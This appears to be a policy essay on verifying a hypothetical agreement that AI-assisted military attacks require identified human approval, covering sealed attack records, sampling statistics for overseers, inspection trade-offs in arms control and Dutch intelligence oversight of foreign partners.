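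The seal proves that a record is unaltered, but not that it was true to begin with. A state could stage a video, tamper with a box or use a drone it had never registered. Enemy jamming could also stop the console's code from reaching the drone, which would make a lawful attack look suspicious. A state might refuse to hand over a record, but an agreement could treat refusal as a violation, since the inspectors would hold a hash proving that the record had existed.

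The proposal requires more human judgement than a rule that someone must press a button. The commander would need enough information to distinguish fighters from civilians "without relying on machine assessment", and would otherwise have to hold fire. A sealed record could show what the commander saw and for how long, but not what the commander understood. It could reveal that the underlying database was years out of date only if investigators could trace the information on the screen to its source.

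In 2014, the two physicists returned to the subject in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* and noted that few people had taken up the idea. They suggested that inspectors might also open some records at random. The Senate's draft defence bill would also require targeting records, but if only the owner holds a record, an ally has no protection against the owner editing it later.

The ally with the telephone records could seal its search logs in the same way. If the sending state later suspected a breach, it could ask for the entries about a particular number and check that nobody had rewritten them. The logs would not show searches of a copy of the records on another machine, just as the overseer in the US Treasury cannot see searches made elsewhere. A promise is therefore easier to check if the ally can keep it by producing a record than if it must prove that something never happened.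 For example, the ally could promise to show where the target's name came from for any attack the sending state questions.

### What inspection gives away

States often refuse inspection even when they have nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which state B could arm secretly and state A tries to detect it. A offers B better terms in return for not arming. If B admits no inspectors, a workable agreement exists only if

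δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where δ is the weight the states give to the next period and λ is the chance that B's attempt to arm succeeds within one period. A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability τ. S is the joint benefit of the agreement, G is B's gain from being armed compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

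With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 3, G = 6 and k = 0.3, the agreement works only if A would detect at least 11% of these attempts. If A's spies would notice just 5%, B will cheat. Inspectors might raise the figure to 30%, but they might also learn where B's defences are weak. If that improved A's prospects in a war enough, A would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. For some weapons, no level of inspection works, because any level that would reassure A would also endanger B.

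Coe and Vaynman find this conflict between transparency and security in several arms races. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments were therefore never sure that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes.

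The conflict should be milder between allies, because they do not expect to fight each other. But an ally may still worry that its partner will leak the information, use it in a trade dispute, or later have a less friendly government.

Better technology does not necessarily make verification easier. In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that solving one verification problem for AI can worsen another. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare large training runs in advance. Each side fears what the other could infer from the monitoring data, so it shares less. The remaining uncertainty gives domestic opponents of the agreement a reason to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI can speed up this cycle because software that is better at detecting violations is also better at extracting secrets from the same data.

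Daley's historical example is the 1963 nuclear test ban talks. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, and the United States wanted seven. Each number depended on both seismology and how much uncertainty the government would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

His main remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected state can verify exactly what leaves the building, a property he calls "filterability". Sealed records come close to this. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that a thief who stole the inspectors' database would find only "strings of gibberish". But each string would have a time attached, so the thief could see how often the state attacked and at what hours. The state could reduce this leak by combining each day's hashes into one, though the inspectors would then know less precisely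 when it sealed each record.

Daley doubts that anyone can yet guarantee filterability against a hostile state. He also points out that a mathematical proof about what a system reveals can't settle how much risk a government should accept.

### Whether verification has to come first

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, a report on the paper by Fujimoto and Benz, concludes, "Verification has to work before any agreement can stand on it." Fujimoto and Benz write more cautiously that agreements without credible verification may bring limited security benefits. They also discuss confidence-building measures, through which states share information without accepting formal limits.

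Some weapons bans have held without verification. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has any system for checking compliance. Those weapons probably offered too little advantage to be worth the condemnation. Unverified bans are riskier when the weapon is more tempting. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after joining. Software that finds targets faster than an enemy can is likely to be tempting too, so a limit on it needs some way to check compliance.

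Verification can also improve after an agreement takes effect, as Europol's checks on American requests for bank data did. Many technical methods require inspectors to enter buildings and install equipment, which usually takes some kind of agreement. States that wait for proven verification before agreeing to anything might therefore never get the access they need to show that it works.

States could start by agreeing to test verification methods. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Two allies could fit glass boxes to a few drones and hold an exercise in which one side tried to forge or omit a record and the other tried to detect it. Both would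 learn how easy it was to cheat, and neither would have to reveal a real operation.

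## Designing a certificate for one military AI limit

Two allies could learn how well a sealing device works from an exercise with forged records, but they would still have to agree on what the records must prove. The condition on the telephone records is hard to check because software can nominate a target without leaving a trace outside the computer that ran it. An attack, by contrast, happens at a particular time and place, uses ammunition, and may have results that people outside the armed forces can see.

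In a hypothetical agreement, State A shares intelligence with its ally B on condition that no AI system attacks a person without approval by an identified human. A wants to certify B's limit before it sends any intelligence. No government appears to have issued such a certificate, so the design has to draw on precedents from surveillance, bank data, deportation and arms control. Methods that worked in those fields may not work for an army.

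### What B promises

B could accept the condition in good faith and still read most of its words differently. If B aims a missile at a building and kills the people inside, its lawyers may call that an attack on an object. The promise would then not cover the children killed in the Minab school. The text should cover any attack that B expects to injure someone, and any attack on a building that B has not recently confirmed to be empty.

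The term "AI system" causes a similar problem. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out software that suggests targets to an officer, and B might read the condition just as narrowly. The simplest solution is to drop the term and require B to record an approval for every missile, bomb and armed drone it uses against people. Then nobody needs to decide whether a particular program counts as AI.

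"Approval" needs a definition that someone can check. B could promise that the officer will see the target's location, a dated image, the source of the information and an estimate of civilian casualties, and that each approval will cover one target for no more than thirty minutes. Without these limits, an officer could approve attacks across a whole district for a week. B would probably insist on an exception for systems that shoot down incoming missiles, because there is no time for approval. A would lose little by agreeing, since these systems would be firing at missiles with no crew.

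A promise that covers all of B's armed forces, intelligence services and contractors does not require B to trace how it used A's intelligence. A might want to limit the promise to attacks that use A's intelligence, because B would accept that more readily, but B would then have to trace each piece of information from A to the attacks it influenced. The US Treasury could not do this kind of tracing with its leads from bank data.

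Even a carefully written text would not prevent every mistake, because an officer can look at an old image and approve the wrong target. The date on the image at least gives the officer a chance to notice that it is old, and lets an inspector ask later why the officer missed it.

### The legal text and who can change it

B's defence minister could put the promise in a directive within a week, but the next minister could withdraw it just as quickly. President Biden's list of prohibited AI uses lasted nineteen months. An act of B's parliament would be harder to undo, and a debate on repeal would give A some warning. A and B also need an agreement with each other, because otherwise B could amend its law without breaking any promise to A.

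B could also change what the law means without amending it. Biden's order on surveillance lets agency heads issue classified guidance on which activities the order covers. B's lawyers might similarly decide in secret that a swarm of forty drones is a single weapon, so one approval is enough for forty attacks. The agreement should require B to send A, within perhaps seven days, any guidance, waiver or court ruling that affects the rule.

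B is most likely to abandon the limit during a war. If the agreement prohibited all waivers, B might break it secretly in an emergency, so it is safer to let B suspend the limit openly. A would then be free to stop sending intelligence that B could use for targeting.

### A supervisor from each country

B needs an inspector who can read classified files, halt the use of a weapon and stay in office afterwards. The Privacy Shield Ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies and had no special protection against dismissal. The American Oversight Board lost its quorum within days of a change of president. If B's constitution permits, its law could require a parliamentary vote to dismiss an inspector and let inspectors stay in office until parliament appoints their successors.

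A would choose a second overseer, as the European Commission does for the US Treasury's searches of bank data, and B would give them a security clearance. B's inspector would know the weapons and could order officers to answer questions, while A's overseer would have less reason to protect B's reputation. The overseer should not come from A's intelligence service if that service receives valuable material from B in return. Europol had this conflict of interest when it checked American requests for bank data, because it wanted the results of the searches. An official who answers to A's parliament would be better.

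### What a sample of records can show

B's consoles would seal a record of each attack so that nobody could alter it later unnoticed. In a large war, A's overseer could not read every record and would have to draw a sample. If a share p of the attacks breaks the rule and the overseer draws n records at random, the chance of missing every breach is about

(1 − p)ⁿ

because each draw misses with probability 1 − p, and all n draws have to miss. If 1% of attacks break the rule, 300 records leave a 5% chance of finding nothing. If only 0.1% do, the same 300 records miss every breach about 74% of the time, and the overseer needs about 3,000 to bring the chance back down to 5%. As a rough guide, the overseer can divide three by the smallest share of breaches that A wants to detect.

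The formula slightly overstates the chance of missing a breach, because it allows the overseer to draw the same record twice. If B carried out 1,000 attacks and ten broke the rule, 300 different records would miss all ten only about 3% of the time. If only one attack broke the rule, the overseer would have to read 950 records for a 95% chance of including it, so sampling would save little work.

A clean sample does not prove that B kept its promise. After 300 clean records, A could reasonably conclude that fewer than 1% of attacks broke the rule, but in a war with 10,000 attacks that could still mean dozens of breaches. The calculation also assumes that the overseer recognises every breach it sees, and a careless approval can look much like a careful one. If 1% of attacks break the rule and the overseer notices only half of those breaches, it has a 22% chance of finding none in 300 records.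 It would need to check about 600 to bring that chance back down to 5%.

The overseer should also deliberately pick some records, such as those of attacks that an officer approved within seconds or that reportedly killed civilians. These records are more likely to reveal a breach, but A cannot use them to estimate how often B breaks the rule.

### Attacks missing from the list

Suppose that B carried out 10,100 attacks, that 100 of them had no human approval, and that B's list contains only the other 10,000. About 1% of all attacks broke the rule, yet the overseer would find no violations whether it checked 300 records, 3,000 or the whole list. A larger sample from an incomplete list does not help, because the formula works only if the overseer samples from all the attacks.

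B could leave attacks off its list without meaning to. A weapon that attacks without approval produces no approval record, so a list compiled from approvals omits the attacks that worry A. B may not even know which of its units use which software. *Dutch watchdog warns intelligence services AIVD and MIVD are not fully in control* (The Hague Insider, September 2026) reported a finding that AI was spreading through the Dutch services faster than the safeguards, with only limited oversight of where and how they used it. In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, Argüello (2026) draws a lesson from nuclear accounting, where the basic task is to know what material exists and who controls it: "States cannot govern what they have not inventoried." The equivalent for an army would be an inventory of its AI models and their versions, suppliers and logs.

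The overseer therefore needs a count of attacks that does not depend on approvals. B has to track how many missiles it has issued, fired and returned, if only to order more, and its flight logs provide a second count. A can also check the list against attacks it has learned about from satellites, hospitals or journalists. If A knew of 60 attacks and all of them were on the list, that would be fairly good evidence that the list was nearly complete, because if B had left out 5% of its attacks, there would be only about a 5% chance that all 60 were listed.

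This reasoning assumes that the 60 attacks are typical, but A is less likely to hear about an attack that B wants to hide. If one of B's intelligence agencies had its own drones and ammunition store, it could escape all these checks. The overseers at the US Treasury have the same blind spot.

### Complaints and courts

An unlawful attack kills many of the people who could have complained about it, and the survivors rarely know what part software played. A family in a bombed village cannot go to a regulator and a court in B as easily as Schrems could in Ireland. If supervisors waited for victims to complain, they would learn about few breaches. The bank data agreement shows that inspection does not depend on complainants.

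Complaints are still useful because B does not choose which attacks they bring to the overseer's attention. Relatives, aid organisations, journalists and B's own soldiers should all be able to submit them. They should not have to show that AI was involved, which only B can know. An approximate time and place and some evidence of injury would be enough, and B would then have to show both supervisors the sealed record.

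If B had no record of an attack it had carried out, the supervisors would count the attack as a breach. B controls the evidence, as Jordan did in *Othman*, so any gap in it should count against B. An enemy might submit false reports, but B could answer most by checking its records, which the complainant would never see. B would publish only yearly totals of complaints and breaches.

Probably no court could give orders to B's army on A's behalf. A's judges have no authority over foreign forces, and the EU has no power over its members' national security. But the Court of Justice could annul the Commission's certificates even though it had no power over the NSA. A's parliament could likewise let a court or an independent committee annul A's certificate. The judges would need jurisdiction only over A's minister. They could check whether the minister had examined B's power to override the promise,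 much as the Court of Justice did with Safe Harbour.

Someone would have to bring the case, and A's law could give that right to the overseer or a parliamentary committee. Annulment would stop A's intelligence from reaching B, but B could continue its attacks without it. The judges might also defer too readily to the minister, as the High Court in London did over Rwanda.

### What suspends the sharing

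The European Commission has never suspended an adequacy decision for the United States, and A's minister would face similar pressure to keep an ally happy. Some consequences should therefore be automatic unless the minister gives parliament reasons for an exception. A's permission to send targeting intelligence could end if B's inspectorate stopped functioning or B failed to produce a record within thirty days, and it could expire after a year in any case.

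A should not stop sharing intelligence with B over every mistake, because B would then have a reason to hide its mistakes. If B reports a breach itself and corrects the cause, A can keep sharing. The Treasury, for example, told SWIFT's auditors about data it had kept too long. If B conceals a breach, A should suspend sharing.

A would also find it hard to make a credible threat to stop all intelligence sharing, because B knows that A would lose what B sends in return and might have to withhold a warning that could save lives. A threat to stop sending only locations and telephone data, while still warning B about terrorist plots, would be more credible. B would also have to agree beforehand not to use A's earlier material in new attacks during a suspension. The overseer could check this in the attack records if those records list the source of the information.

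### The Dutch assessments of foreign services

The Netherlands already has a system for deciding how far to trust foreign intelligence services. A 2017 law requires the civilian service, the AIVD, and the military service, the MIVD, to assess a foreign service in writing before they cooperate with it. Their independent supervisor, a committee known as the CTIVD, explained the requirements in CTIVD's *Assessment Framework* (2018). Each "weighting note" has to cover five criteria:

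1. the service's place in a democratic system, including independent oversight
2. the country's respect for human rights
3. the service's professionalism and reliability, including whether it keeps agreements not to pass information on
4. the service's legal powers and technical possibilities
5. the protection it gives to data, including data about people who live elsewhere

The committee recommended the fourth criterion after the Snowden disclosures, when it found that the Dutch services did not always know enough about their partners' powers to justify trusting those partners. If a partner reveals too little about itself, the services should treat that as a strong reason not to cooperate.

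The human rights criterion includes the risk of unlawful targeting, so it is similar to the hypothetical certificate. The services must assess whether the partner's state is using force and whether Dutch information could contribute to unlawful violence. They must reassess the relationship if there are concrete indications that the information has done so. None of the criteria specifically concerns AI.

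The responsible minister approves each relationship but can delegate this to the head of the service. Before passing on personal data, staff must check that the transfer is within the limits in the note and is necessary and proportionate in each case. In an emergency, such as signs of an imminent terrorist attack, the minister can allow a transfer to a service that has no note.

The Dutch committee, CTIVD, has the access that B's inspector would need. It can search the services' systems directly, enter their premises and question staff under oath, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*. But ministers do not always accept its conclusions. In February 2025 the committee told parliament that some of the services' cybersecurity work with private companies had no legal basis, which the ministers disputed.

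In 2018 the CTIVD reviewed the weighting notes on the closest partners, which its report *The AIVD and MIVD weighting notes for the international cooperation* (2018) identifies as European security services and signals intelligence partners. The CTIVD's appendix on defects, *Gebreken in de inhoud van de wegingsnotities* (2018), describes structural and incidental faults in the AIVD's notes. The state's procedure was detailed, but the AIVD's form covered the most serious risk, unlawful force, with a single question and did not explain when staff should add safeguards. The CTIVD considered it necessary for the AIVD to write a policy on this.

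The system faced a harder test after Donald Trump returned to office. DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025) describes an April 2025 investigation by two Dutch news organisations, which found that the services had not reduced their cooperation with the United States or officially reviewed its terms. Pieter Bindt, a former head of the MIVD, called a re-evaluation a "no-brainer".

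By October the heads of both services had said publicly that they had become more cautious. Peter Reesink of the MIVD confirmed that "we sometimes don't tell things anymore", according to DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025). Erik Akerboom of the AIVD said his service now decided case by case and was alert to the politicisation of intelligence and to human rights violations. Meanwhile, the Dutch were exchanging more information, including raw data, with a group of northern European services.

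The Dutch services thus did something the Commission has not, and they could do it because withholding one file does not end a relationship. But Akerboom would not say what the Netherlands was withholding, so Washington could not easily tell which conduct had caused the change or how to reverse it. This gave Washington little reason to behave differently. Neither director could rule out that raw data about Dutch citizens was still reaching the United States.

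B would also have reason to watch how A supervises its own services, because A's overseer would learn B's secrets. In September 2026, the Dutch watchdogs warned that planned new powers would come with far less oversight, as DutchNews' *Intelligence watchdogs warn new spy powers threaten rule of law* (2026) reports. An agreement requiring both A and B to give notice of legal changes would cover this.

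### Whether states would accept outside reviewers

The Dutch services can assess a partner without its permission, but A's overseer could work only if B opened its records. An exercise that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran at five regional meetings in 2025 gives some evidence of how governments feel about outside review. Afina published the results in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* in 2026.

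Participants played officials who had two months to buy three AI systems during an escalating conflict. The systems were electronic warfare equipment, a swarm of surveillance drones, and software that advises commanders, including on the use of force. For each system, participants voted for three of ten measures that would help a buyer trust the product.

For the software that advises commanders, they favoured regular legal reviews, access to information about how the supplier had trained and tested it, and a requirement that the supplier keep it reliable. Some also chose digital forensics, because investigators may need to reconstruct a decision that an opaque system influenced. They put more weight on performance reviews for the drones, and for electronic warfare they put more weight on taking over maintenance from the supplier.

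Regular audits by an independent third party received few votes for any of the systems. Participants in the West Asian and Middle Eastern meeting gave them almost none, while those from Europe and North America were more open to them. Many participants recognised that outside experts could supply skills they lacked but worried about confidentiality. They suggested vetting the reviewers carefully or giving the work to a parliamentary body or another part of government.

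These votes concerned what a buyer wants from a supplier, not what one state will show another. The participants were not all government officials, and Afina treats the results as indicative only. With only three votes, participants could also leave out a measure without opposing it. Still, a government that hesitates to let an auditor test its software is unlikely to welcome a foreign official into its operations room. A might do better to start with B's legal reviews and test results, which B needs anyway, and ask for access to attack records once B's own inspector has examined some.

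### Allies and rivals

An ally might accept an overseer because it wants A's intelligence and does not expect to fight A. A rival receives no intelligence that A could withhold, and would fear that its attack records might help A in a war. A would not trust the rival's inspectors either. A's main remaining penalty would be to abandon its own limit, which would deter the rival only if the rival benefited from A's restraint.

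Rivals therefore have to start with promises that both sides already want to keep. Afina reports that participants in UNIDIR's consultations called the Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons "low-hanging fruit" and thought other nuclear powers might later join it. Argüello expects that military AI may not allow inspections as intrusive as those in the nuclear field, and argues that states that don't trust each other can still make their behaviour more predictable. The proposals include permanent contact points, prompt reports of serious incidents and ways to distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack.

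Suppose a software fault causes one of A's drones to kill a rival's soldiers. Explaining the fault within the hour might prevent retaliation, but the rival would have good reason to suspect an excuse. A could support its account by releasing the sealed record of that one attack. Unless the rival already had the record's hash, it could not tell whether A had written the record afterwards.

A partner can also become a risk, or even a rival. The Dutch services reportedly rated Austria high risk after discovering that Russian intelligence had infiltrated the Austrian service. In its annual report for 2025, the AIVD (2026) wrote that American military action in Venezuela and Iran had shown that Washington would intervene where it thought other countries threatened its position. A Dutch draft law would let the government formally designate a foreign service as an adversary, according to Gore-Langton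 (2026) in *Dutch spy agencies to get more powers against foreign enemies*.

A's overseer could take home detailed knowledge of how B fights, and B will consider this before admitting the overseer. The agreement could require the overseer's notes to stay in B's building, much as European reviewers could read some documents only at the US Treasury. The overseer would report to A the number of records checked, the breaches found and any refusal to produce a record, which is all A needs to decide whether to keep sharing.
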